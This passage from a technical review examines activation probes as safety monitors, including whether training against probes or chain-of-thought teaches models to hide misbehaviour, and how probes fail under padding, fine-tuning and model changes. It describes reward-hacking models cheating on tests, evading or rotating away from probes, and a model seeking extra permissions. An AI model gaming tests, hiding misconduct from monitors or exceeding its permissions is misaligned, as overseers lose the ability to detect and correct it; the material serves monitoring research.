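OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards graders gave. OpenAI's standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training, and repeating the training for GPT-5.4 Instant gave the same result. In separate experiments, various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined. All but one of those experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had for any released model.

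Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. Its remaining concern is about things a model rarely writes. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader penalises it only in those. That would be 15 in a million of all the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking (the review gives 150, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model could learn to omit such remarks while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed such signs at perhaps 3%.

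It added that OpenAI may use so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it exceeds the amount used in most published experiments. The slip makes that comparison less certain, but the general point is sound, because experiments on small models may be a poor guide to the effect of weak pressure over a very long run. In Redwood's example, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action, but overseers would lose the earlier warning that the model had bad aims.

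Both accidents involved written reasoning, so OpenAI's result is only weak evidence about how activations would respond to a probe score. But the accidents do show that a monitor's evidence can reach the reward without anyone intending it. The same could happen with a probe. If a grader reads a log showing that a safety monitor intervened, it may mark the attempt down for that reason, even though no engineer connected the probe to the reward.

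Even complete separation from training would not keep a monitor reliable indefinitely. Redwood points out that training on outputs alone can spill over into a model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. A developer can therefore follow Mowshowitz's rule by training only on outputs (X) and still change the reasoning that produces them (M). Redwood's reviewer thinks that campaigners and company staff should not focus too heavily on preventing training on chains of thought, since spillover and data from earlier models may well matter more than a small amount of accidental chain-of-thought grading.

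### Whether a signal kept out of training can prevent anything

A probe's signal prevents nothing unless someone acts on it, but the rule forbids only some kinds of action. With the model's weights fixed, a live probe can still block a dangerous reply or alert a person. A developer can also respond to an alarm by changing whatever rewarded the misbehaviour.

Goodfire's suggestion to repair faulty test environments works this way. In the coding example, suppose that alarms lead the developer to a flaw in the tests, and that fixing it cuts the task reward from 0.9 to zero for both the cheating the probe detects and the cheating it misses. Honest work, at 0.4, becomes the best option without any penalty based on the probe's score. The probe only has to catch enough cheating to reveal the flaw, and it remains useful afterwards because no attempt was rewarded for scoring low on it. The repair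 would fail if the undetected cheating relied on a different flaw that no alarm had revealed.

Other misbehaviour has no cause that a developer can simply repair. A developer who finds a model deceiving its users for no obvious reason will try several changes and want to know which worked. The model's outputs may not show this, since a model that deceives well looks honest, and the quickest test is to run the probe again. Each time the developer keeps a change because the probe's score fell, they select again for a low score. The developer could keep one detector out of these decisions and run it only at the end. But if that detector flags the model, the developer has to decide what to change next and has no unused detector left to check the result.

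## The case for training on probes under stated conditions

Some researchers accept that training against a probe can reward a model for hiding what the probe is meant to detect, but still think a complete ban goes too far. One is Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda points out that all training optimises a model against some imperfect stand-in for what its developers want. Developers already train on a model's outputs, even though a deceptive model can fake them. Nanda thinks nobody yet has the evidence to say that activations should be off limits when outputs are not.

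Activations might also show why a model behaved as it did, which outputs cannot. Nanda would like to train on whether a model acted for the right reasons or behaved well only because it recognised it was being watched. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, similarly value probes because they can reward "good internal processes" as well as good answers.

Nanda is defending research into training on probes, and does not know whether developers should ever use the results on their most capable models. He expected them to hold off for some time because the method would be awkward to build into their training systems. A commenter replied that this would take a few days at most. If so, there is less time to do the research before developers could start using the method.

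### What hiding costs

Nanda's case rests largely on the idea that training tends to find the easiest way to do well at a task. If a model can do well only by evading the probe, the probe has to withstand every method of evasion that training can find. But if the model can also do well by behaving properly, evasion only has to be harder to learn than proper behavior.

In the earlier coding example, cheating earned the same task reward (0.9) whether or not the probe caught it, so the model lost nothing by hiding it. Suppose instead that hiding the cheating makes it less effective and cuts its task reward to 0.35. After the penalty, hidden cheating is worth 0.25 and honest work 0.3, so training favours honest work. On this view, the easier it is for the model to change the signal rather than the behaviour, the worse it is to train on the probe. The pseudonymous LessWrong writer williawa (2026)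 likewise suggests in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* that some methods may remove a lot of misbehaviour with very little loss of interpretability, while others may remove little misbehaviour and lose a lot of interpretability.

How hard it is to hide from a probe depends on what the probe detects. Suppose an agent passes its tests by copying the expected outputs from the test file into its program. It needs information about those outputs to cheat, so erasing that information from its activations would make the cheat fail. The activations may also encode that the program is short, because copied answers make short programs, but the cheat doesn't depend on shortness. If the probe had learnt to detect shortness, the agent could evade it by adding useless lines and go on cheating.

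Those who would allow such training therefore want the probe to read a feature that the behaviour requires. This condition is sensible but not sufficient, because an honest programmer who reads the tests also has the expected outputs in mind, and penalising that feature would also penalise honest work. The probe would have to detect something that only cheating requires, perhaps that the agent is using the expected outputs instead of calculating.

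The agent needs the information, but not in any particular direction. Training can change the direction in which one layer writes a feature and make a matching change to how later layers read it, leaving the model's outputs exactly the same. A fixed linear probe can then miss a feature that the agent still relies on.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) gives an example of a feature that a model needs for its training task. The model is trained on mathematics written in pirate-speak, but its developers want it to learn only the mathematics. Removing the "pirate" direction from each update fails because the model still has to predict pirate-speak, so it learns another way to represent it. Goodfire's principle is "not fighting backprop", where backprop is the procedure that calculates how each weight should change.

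### Gradients and rewards

Passing a probe's derivative back into the model, also called passing gradients through the probe, tells every update which way to move the activations. If the developer instead subtracts λp from the reward, as in the coding example, a typical update is proportional to

(R − λp − baseline) · ∂ log π(text)/∂θ

where R is the task reward, the baseline is an average reward, θ stands for the model's weights, and π(text) is the probability the model gave to what it wrote. Here p is only a number that strengthens, weakens or reverses the update. With the weights fixed, the same prompt and text always produce the same activations and the same score. The reward can therefore favour one text over another, but it cannot favour one way of representing a text over another way of representing the same text.

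williawa thinks this makes rewards much safer. Imagine 32 attempts at a task, of which a good probe flags 16. Nearly all of the other 16 really are honest, so what training reinforces is mostly honesty. With gradients, the easiest change is a slight shift in the activations, because cheating involves much of the network and the probe reads only one direction.

A commenter on Nanda's post guessed, to the contrary, that gradients through one probe would most likely defeat only that probe, while a model that learnt evasion through rewards might evade other probes too. Another commenter compared probes to reward models, the networks that score answers in ordinary training. Reward models are roughly probes on a final layer, and developers have used them for years without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is normally a separate network, and the model in training cannot change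 the reward model's activations, so the comparison is reassuring only about designs that keep the probed network separate from the model being trained.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes using a probe to help train a model to retract or correct its own false claims. The probe ran on the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text, so the model in training could influence those activations only through its words. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so gibberish that scored well on the probe would earn little reward.

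Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model protects the probe, but it no longer reads the activations of the model that developers are worried about. If that model cheats in a way that leaves no trace in its text, the probe can't detect it. The probe still takes little compute, but it loses the main advantage of reading the model's own activations.

### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

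Byrnes would keep the two apart inside a single system, and bases this on human compassion. People can feel distress merely because they believe a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to the brain's own beliefs, which makes it a form of training on interpretability.

In Byrnes's account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. It updates beliefs to predict events better, and it updates desires, which Byrnes roughly models as a linear score computed from beliefs, in response to reward. Distress about a friend can therefore change what a person wants without directly changing the belief that caused the distress, so the reward does not degrade the information it depends on.

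The protection is partial, because a half-formed plan for evading the probe may earn some reward, and training can then improve on it. Byrnes also calls the separation a "huge disanalogy" between brains and language models, which lack it. One commenter suggested letting a probe's rewards update only the weights responsible for desires, but added that such weights may not exist and that nobody knows how to create them without making the model less capable. williawa ranks Byrnes's design as the safest of four, ahead of the frozen copy, plain rewards and gradients through the probe, but expects it to be quite hard to build with language models.

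### Limiting how far the model moves

williawa's example of 32 attempts describes the beginning of training. Hidden cheating may be rare then, but if it earns more than honest work, it will spread. A common way to restrain it is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. The developer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The solution has a simple form:

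final share ∝ starting share × e^(reward/β)

Suppose that half the attempts begin as honest and that the probe misses 5% of the cheats. With the rewards from the original coding example, where hiding is free, and every attempt of a kind earning that kind's average, the outcomes are:

| Setting | Honest | Cheating the probe detects | Cheating the probe misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
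| Loose limit (β = 0.1), penalty λ = 1 | 12% | 0.6% | 88% |
| Tight limit (β = 0.5), penalty λ = 1 | 60% | 31% | 8% |
| Tight limit (β = 0.5), penalty λ = 3 | 86% | 2% | 12% |

Under the loose limit, hidden cheating grows from one attempt in 40 to become dominant. The tight limit works much better, especially with a large penalty λ. Raising λ doesn't help without a limit, but it helps here because it removes detectable cheating while the limit slows the spread of hidden cheating. "Limited pressure" should therefore mean limiting how far training can move the model, rather than using a small penalty.

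The scope of the limit also matters. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) applies it only to harmless exchanges. This helps keep the model useful but does little to stop changes in how it handles harmful requests.

A tight limit also restricts what the model can learn. In a comment quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), Byrnes considers a model that keeps learning indefinitely while a fixed judge corrects it. Strong optimisation will eventually fool the judge, but if the optimisation is weak, other learning may carry the model too far from good behaviour for slight corrections to bring it back. The post's writer is more hopeful that regular corrections from several different judges could keep the drift in check.

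### Refitting the probe

When a feature moves to a new direction, a developer can refit the probe to find it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does this after every update, running a fixed set of labelled texts through the changed model and refitting the probe to the new activations. Moving the feature then brings no lasting benefit, so the model has to behave differently or represent the property in a form that the probe cannot learn. But because the labelled texts stay the same, refitting wouldn't teach the probe about a new kind of misconduct.

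Nanda worries more about refitting the probe during training than about keeping it frozen. A model trained against a frozen probe may move the feature to where that probe can't detect it, but a developer can probably find it afterwards with a new probe. Refitting prevents this fairly harmless way of evading the probe, and so may favour models that are hard to probe at all.

A commenter asked why one more refit should be riskier than the decision to start, since a feature that has so far moved only to places where a linear probe could find it will probably do so again. Nanda replied that the risk accumulates with repetition. If each refit had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of moving the feature out of a linear probe's reach, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 independent refits would be 63%. But the chance per refit may be close to zero if good behaviour is easy to learn,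 and the Zurich and Tübingen researchers report that new linear probes could still read the property after training. They also passed gradients through the probe, the route that williawa trusts least, so the safety of one choice may depend heavily on the others.

### Keeping some monitors back

Every version of the proposal needs a way to check whether it worked. Bronson Schoen, replying to Nanda, argued that this is the real difference between training on outputs and training on activations. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's reasoning, and then its activations. If a developer trains on activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the activations may have become obfuscated, and there is no deeper level left to inspect.

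Nanda answered that there are many ways to read activations. If linear probes fail, non-linear probes may still work, as may activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire similarly proposes using quick tools for training and slower, more thorough ones for a final test. It acknowledges that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so training that defeats one may weaken others.

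*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an example from Matt MacDermott that shows the value of keeping a test out of training. Suppose 90 of 100 training methods produce misaligned models, and a test passes nine of the ten aligned models and nine of the 90 misaligned ones. Half of the models that pass are then aligned. If the developer instead trains every model to pass, and passing is easy to fake, all 100 pass and only ten are aligned. The figure of ten in 100 assumes that faking a pass is easier than behaving well, which is the point in dispute.

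Developers can also train on a held-back monitor by accident, as Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) warns. Schoen expects developers to assume that a useful method causes no obfuscation until someone proves otherwise. Nanda thinks such proof would be easy to produce, but he also wants critics to show that the damaged tool was worth having. In February 2026, he considered misuse probes the only important use of model internals so far. His argument is weaker now that developers want activation monitors to compensate for less readable reasoning.

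### Whether developers know what a probe has found

The hardest objection to answer is that developers seldom know whether a probe detects something the behaviour depends on. The examples used to train a probe usually differ in several ways. For instance, models represent a request's harmfulness separately from their refusal to answer it, so a probe trained on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones could have learnt either. A commenter replying to the LessWrong question *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* makes this objection to Goodfire's plan to choose which parts of each update a model learns from, arguing that unless developers can interpret every part, "the selection pressure just goes into the parts that you don't know about".

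Scott Alexander describes a case of this kind in *The Story So Far* (2026). Anthropic's researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when its Mythos model took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on a computer. When they suppressed those features, the model became more aggressive, apparently because the features had helped it recognise dangers and hold back. The researchers altered activations in a finished model, but a developer who penalised the same features in training could have removed the model's caution.

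Anthropic found this out by intervening, and intervention is also the best reply to the objection. Prasad and colleagues point out that if changing a feature reliably changes the behaviour, the feature does more than correlate with it. A developer can run this test before training. In the coding example, erasing the expected outputs would stop the cheat, but erasing the program's length would not.

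Such a test describes the model only as it is before training, and training may later produce a substitute for the feature. The developer would have to repeat the test during training, and stop training if the agent could cheat without the feature. Even then, the test needs examples of cheating, and the developer may not find any if the agent has learnt to hide it.

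## Whether a probe stays accurate when the traffic or the model changes

A probe can lose accuracy even if nobody trains a model against it or tries to evade it. Its weights are fitted to one set of examples and one version of a model, and both go out of date. Users may start pasting in whole codebases, or engineers may replace the model with a fine-tuned successor. A difference between a probe's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

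### Inputs far longer than the training examples

Kramár and colleagues designed their Gemini study to test how well probes handle changes in traffic. They trained probes to detect cyberattack requests, using short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on nine sets of prompts that each differed in some way from the training data. For example, the ordinary harmless prompts used for training came from one Google product, while those used for testing were coding prompts from another. Two of the nine sets contained jailbreaks, and no classifier caught all the jailbreaks.

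The largest change was in length. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. To make long test prompts, the researchers padded a request with code from several software projects. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, close to Gemini's limit. In the harmful long prompts, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last project. Except in one comparison, the researchers used no long prompts for training, and they used none to set thresholds.

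| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of token scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
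| Maximum-based probe | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 82.14% | 9.84% |
| Rolling-attention probe (selected) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.7% | 19.67% |

The probes perform similarly on short attacks, but the mean linear probe missed nearly all the long ones because padding lowers the average score. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80) / 100 = +0.2, so a probe with its cut-off at zero flags the prompt. The mean falls to zero at 120 tokens. At 100,000 tokens it is (20 × 5 − 99,980) / 100,000, or about −1, which is what a prompt with no harmful request would score.

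With attention weighting, it takes a longer prompt to produce this effect, but the effect still occurs. If each of the 20 harmful tokens gets 148 (about e⁵) times the weight of an ordinary token, they account for 75% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt. In a 100,000-token prompt they account for only 3%, and the score is again well below zero.

Padding cannot lower the score of a probe that uses the highest token score, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of triggering the probe, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance (1 − (1 − 0.000001)^900,000). Neighbouring tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows how the same probe could flag 1.12% of ordinary short prompts and 82.14% of harmless long ones.

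The selected probe combines the two approaches by taking an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and keeping the highest. With equal weights, one stray token at +5 among nine at −1 gives an average of −0.4, which raises no alarm. A harmful passage that fills a window with tokens at +5 gives an average of +5, however long the rest of the prompt is.

Training on long inputs also worked, cutting the share of long attacks that the attention probe missed from 87.88% to 1.34%. This shows that the model's activations already contained evidence of the attacks. But training required 22 times the resources, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues got similar overall accuracy without the extra resources by using a better rule for combining token scores.

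That rule suits cyberattack requests, which a short passage can be enough to identify. It may suit other properties less well. With McKenzie and colleagues' probe for high-stakes interactions, rules based on the highest-scoring token or window did worse than averaging the scores.

The selected probe missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, about three times its miss rate on short attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. These attacks begin innocently and turn malicious over several turns, so perhaps no ten-token window scores high enough to be flagged. The training examples may also have been too artificial, since the researchers made harmless ones by joining single prompts. The moving-average probe missed only 5.41% of the attacks, but it flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half as many attacks as the selected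 probe but raised more false alarms.

The gap between 13.69% and 99.13% is far too large to be noise, though many of these figures have wide error bars and real long inputs are more varied than requests padded with code. A developer who had tested the mean probe only on short prompts would have missed this gap.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

Listing all the ways harmless text can resemble harmful text is harder than measuring length. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues tried to stop their high-stakes probe from relying on keywords. They generated about 8,000 synthetic training examples, fitted a classifier that only counted words, and discarded the examples it classified most easily. The finished probe still flagged "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit". Jokes about serious subjects caused the opposite error by lowering its score, and it also made errors on serious content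 in a harmless setting.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) measured how common such false alarms are. Tsatsos trained a linear probe on each of four open models with training data from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests. For example, XSTest pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with a prompt that asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos then tested the probes on prompts from other sources, including 1,319 from OR-Bench that sound harmful but are benign, 655 toxic ones and 500 ordinary instructions.

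At their default cut-off, the probes flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions, 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, and 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the prompts labelled benign may be harmful, but probably not a third of them.

The probes did detect more than vocabulary. When Tsatsos tested them on types of XSTest prompt absent from their training data, their AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. Their advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where they scored 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the model, against 0.64 for the text classifier. A probe can therefore pass a test designed to defeat keyword matching and still depend heavily on how alarming a request sounds.

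A probe's false positive rate depends on who uses the service. Suppose a probe flags 1% of ordinary harmless requests and 35% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. If the dangerous-sounding requests make up 1% of harmless traffic, the overall false positive rate is about 1.3%. If a security company signs up and that share rises to 10%, the rate rises to 4.4%, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed.

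### Thresholds that do not carry over

Tsatsos also set the threshold in a way many developers would find natural, so that it caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, because they got lower scores than XSTest's unsafe ones. Part of the drop may come from overfitting, since a probe with thousands of weights can give its own 450 training prompts unusually extreme scores.

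An operator who relied on the 90% figure would badly misjudge how much protection the probe gives. McKenzie and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Their probe consistently rated conversations in new datasets as lower-stakes than they were.

### What fine-tuning does to a frozen probe

Updating a model changes its probe's input, even if the same users ask the same questions. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and measured their accuracy after twelve kinds of routine model update. Some updates quantised the model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. The rest fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

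Duan tested 2,520 combinations of model, property to detect, layer and sample of training data. Duan classed a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe whose AUROC ended below 0.70 as unusable.

Quantisation did little harm to probe accuracy. Depending on the method, 0.8% to 3.3% of probes had a big drop, and none of the 840 became unusable. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% had a big drop and 13.75% became unusable. The difference makes sense because quantisation is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, while fine-tuning is meant to change it. Merging the LoRA weights into the model or keeping them separate made almost no difference, so the weight changes themselves caused the damage.

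The property also mattered a great deal. These figures cover all the updates together, including quantisation:

| What the probe detects | Median change in AUROC | Probes with a big drop | Median change in catch rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that a model should refuse | −0.005 | 8% | −3 points |
| High-stakes situations | −0.014 | 21% | −12 points |
| Harmful prompts | −0.024 | 36% | −10 points |
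| Personal information | −0.089 | 57% | −7 points |

For high-stakes situations, AUROC fell by 0.014 and the catch rate at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. At such a strict threshold, small changes in the scores of a few harmless cases can change the catch rate a lot. The catch rates are rough, because each monitor had at most about 150 harmless test cases, and 1% of those is only one or two false positives. They may also be optimistic, since measuring a catch rate at a fixed false positive rate normally means choosing a new threshold after the update. An operator who kept the old threshold could do worse.

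Probes that read the model's replies may be more fragile than these figures suggest. In a small additional test by Duan, AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes that read replies and by 0.03 for those that read prompts.

### Why a probe can survive a rotation of 35 degrees

Tsatsos tested larger changes to the model and got a more reassuring result. Each of the four base models had two successors, a chat model from the same developer and a distilled reasoning model. The reasoning model was distilled by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, unaltered, to both successors. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

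The activations had changed. Tsatsos computed a "safety direction" for each model as the difference in mean activations between unsafe and safe prompts. In the successor models, this direction had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A linear probe measures only movement along its own weight vector w, so a rotation of that size does not necessarily make it inaccurate.

If activations have just two entries, a probe with weights (1, 0) uses only the first. If the average unsafe activation minus the average safe one is (4, 0) in the base model and (4, 2.3) in its successor, the direction of the difference has changed by 30 degrees, but the gap between the two groups' average probe scores is still 4. Lee and Kondor make the general point that moving a set of probes to another model requires only that the two models' activations match in the part the probes can detect.

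If the whole gap had instead rotated away from w without changing length, the probe would keep a share of the gap equal to the cosine of the angle. At 30 degrees it would keep 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the distilled models, Tsatsos's probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe could achieve, more than expected from the angles in all four cases. So the size of a rotation is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Directions unrelated to safety had also rotated by similar amounts.

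The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Duan's most stable monitor, which detects requests that a model should refuse, also used XSTest, and only 8% of those probes had a big drop. Tsatsos also chose the layer where safe and unsafe prompts were easiest to separate, while Duan averaged over six layers regardless of their quality. Tsatsos's result is therefore good evidence that a well-placed probe for one kind of harm can survive fine-tuning, but it gives little reason to expect the same of a probe for personal information.

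### How the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

A stable AUROC shows that the ranking has survived, but not that harmful and harmless cases still fall on the right sides of the threshold. Suppose three harmful prompts score 2, 3 and 4, three harmless ones score −1, 0 and 1, and the threshold is 1.5. The probe makes no mistakes. An update then lowers every score by 2:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | AUROC | Harmful caught at 1.5 | Harmless flagged at 1.5 |
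|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 2, 3, 4 | −1, 0, 1 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Scores fall by 2 | 0, 1, 2 | −3, −2, −1 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Scores rise by 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

When an update adds roughly the same vector v to every activation, the probe's score changes from w·h + b to w·h + w·v + b. Every score shifts by about w·v, so the order of the cases stays the same.

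Something similar seems to have happened in Tsatsos's distilled models. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same cut-off flagged 38% to 68%. Yet the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042, and it rose in two of the four families. A developer who checked only the AUROC would have approved the probes for the distilled models and then received many more complaints from users.

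If a new model shifts a probe's scores, the threshold is fairly easy to correct. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so an operator can run stored, unlabeled traffic through the new model and adjust the threshold until the probe flags the same small share as before. This restores the false positive rate, but it restores the catch rate only if the probe still ranks harmful traffic above harmless traffic as well as it did on the old model.

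### Refitting and realigning a probe

When the ranking has also worsened, the obvious fix is to retrain the probe. Duan retrained probes for 42 combinations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The new models still represented the property, but the old probes were using the wrong direction.

Refitting also helps with new traffic, and it needs little labelling. McKenzie and colleagues added 32 labelled examples from the new data to their probe's training set, which raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, which take a few hours to label, the AUROC rose above 0.97, higher than that of a prompted 70-billion-parameter language model.

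Harmful examples are hard to find. Suppose an operator wants 16 harmful and 16 harmless exchanges from a service where one exchange in 10,000 is harmful. The operator would have to read about 160,000 randomly sampled exchanges to find the 16 harmful ones. Reading only the exchanges that the old probe flagged would be much quicker, but it would leave out the attacks that the old probe misses, which are the most important ones for training the new probe.

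After a change of model, there is a way around this. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one, and fitted a linear map A that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one. The frozen probe then scores the mapped activation:

z = w·(Ah) + b

Of 216 combinations in this test, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard, but typical results were much better. The probes for personal information had started at about 0.855 and ended between 0.853 and 0.861. The repair failed when Duan shuffled the pairs of activations before fitting the map, so the map must have used a real correspondence between the two models.

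This is the most practical repair for routine updates, because the operator needs only a copy of the old model and some ordinary text. But Duan tested only two small models and judged the repairs by AUROC, so an operator would still have to check the threshold. The results also don't cover models that were rewarded during training for evading the probe, in which the evidence the probe reads may have changed.

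Checking every probe after every update takes time, so Duan also trained a predictor to identify the probes most likely to fail. It uses only facts available before the update, such as the layer, the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. On a family of updates excluded from its training data, its ranking of the damage had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. That is accurate enough to decide which probes to test first, but not to replace the tests.

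### Probes that move between models

A developer who switches to an unrelated model cannot reuse an ordinary probe. The new model's activations may have a different number of entries, and even if the number is the same, the entries mean different things. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) avoids this problem by describing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors.

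They run 300 or 600 anchors through a model once and store the activations, joining those from every layer into one long vector. For a new text with vector g, they compute the angle between g and each anchor's vector a:

angle = arccos( g·a / (‖g‖ ‖a‖) )

The probe's input is the resulting list of angles. Every model yields one angle per anchor, so a probe trained on one model can score texts on another after the anchors have been run through the second model once, without labels. Rotating all of a model's vectors together would leave every angle unchanged, which suggests why such a probe might also stay accurate after fine-tuning, although real updates are not exact rotations.

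On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the above-chance AUROC (the part above 0.5) that a similar probe achieved when trained directly on the target model. In one safety-monitoring test, for instance, the directly trained probe scored 0.95 and the transferred one 0.86. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured the catch rate at a 10% false positive rate, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

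Some probes failed when transferred to another model. One that predicted whether a model would answer a mathematics problem correctly had an AUROC of 0.52 on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, hardly better than guessing, while a probe trained directly on that model reached 0.79. Safety probes also transferred poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, with AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.67 on two datasets, and only somewhat better to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The safety figures are uncertain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe replies.

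Bakker and Louizos also report that anchored probes lost less accuracy than standard ones after quantisation and fine-tuning. But they tested this with XSTest, the easiest case in Duan's benchmark, so the result is weak evidence that anchoring would help the probes for personal information, which need it more.

A failed transfer is dangerous mainly because the operator may not notice it. A portable probe is attractive because it needs no labels from the new model, but without labels the operator can't directly check whether it works. Lee and Kondor offer a partial check. They move a whole bank of probes together, again using unlabelled text, and calculate how much of the direction of any probe outside the bank is covered by the bank. If the share is very low, the bank gives no reason to expect that probe to transfer.

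Moving a bank of 11 probes from one of Alibaba's Qwen models to a Mistral model gave AUROCs ranging from 0.97 for sentiment to 0.67 for jailbreaking. The coverage check did not predict the failures very well. In a separate test, a bank of eight probes covered only 1.4% of the direction of a probe for privacy violations, yet aligning the two models' full activations moved that probe successfully, with an AUROC of 0.93 on the Mistral model. Lee and Kondor count such cases as silent failures because nothing had justified trusting them in advance, but an operator might reasonably call them successes that the check would have rejected. The check is better used to decide which probes need labelled tests before use.

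### Asking the model to classify first

Another approach changes the probe's input instead of the probe. In prompted probing, the system adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the reply to the user.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested the effect of instructing the model to classify messages as "malicious" or "benign" on unfamiliar attacks. They used three open models and 13 collections of prompts, leaving each collection out of the training data in turn. The instruction raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points out of 100 and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and collection. Meaningless classes, "A" and "B", worked about as well, so the improvement in ranking came from the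 request to classify rather than from naming the harm.

Adding an instruction to the input can give a modest gain for very little computation. The gain was largest where the original probe was weakest, and one of the three models hardly benefited. But an instruction merely to read the message carefully cut the score on one collection from 83 to 63. David and Fomin describe the gain as better ranking, not recalibration, so an operator who adds an instruction still has to choose a new threshold. The changed input makes the old threshold obsolete anyway.

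### Noticing that the traffic has changed

All these repairs depend on someone noticing that one is needed. Engineers know when they have updated a model, but they get no notice when users start sending different inputs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested an automatic alarm for such changes. The classifiers in the study read text instead of activations, but the alarm uses only their scores, so the same method could run on a probe.

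The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set from normal traffic. For each possible score x, it finds the share of recent scores at or below x and the corresponding share in the reference set. The largest difference between the two shares is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max over x of | F_recent(x) − F_reference(x) |

If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25. The system raises an alarm when D exceeds a limit set using normal traffic.

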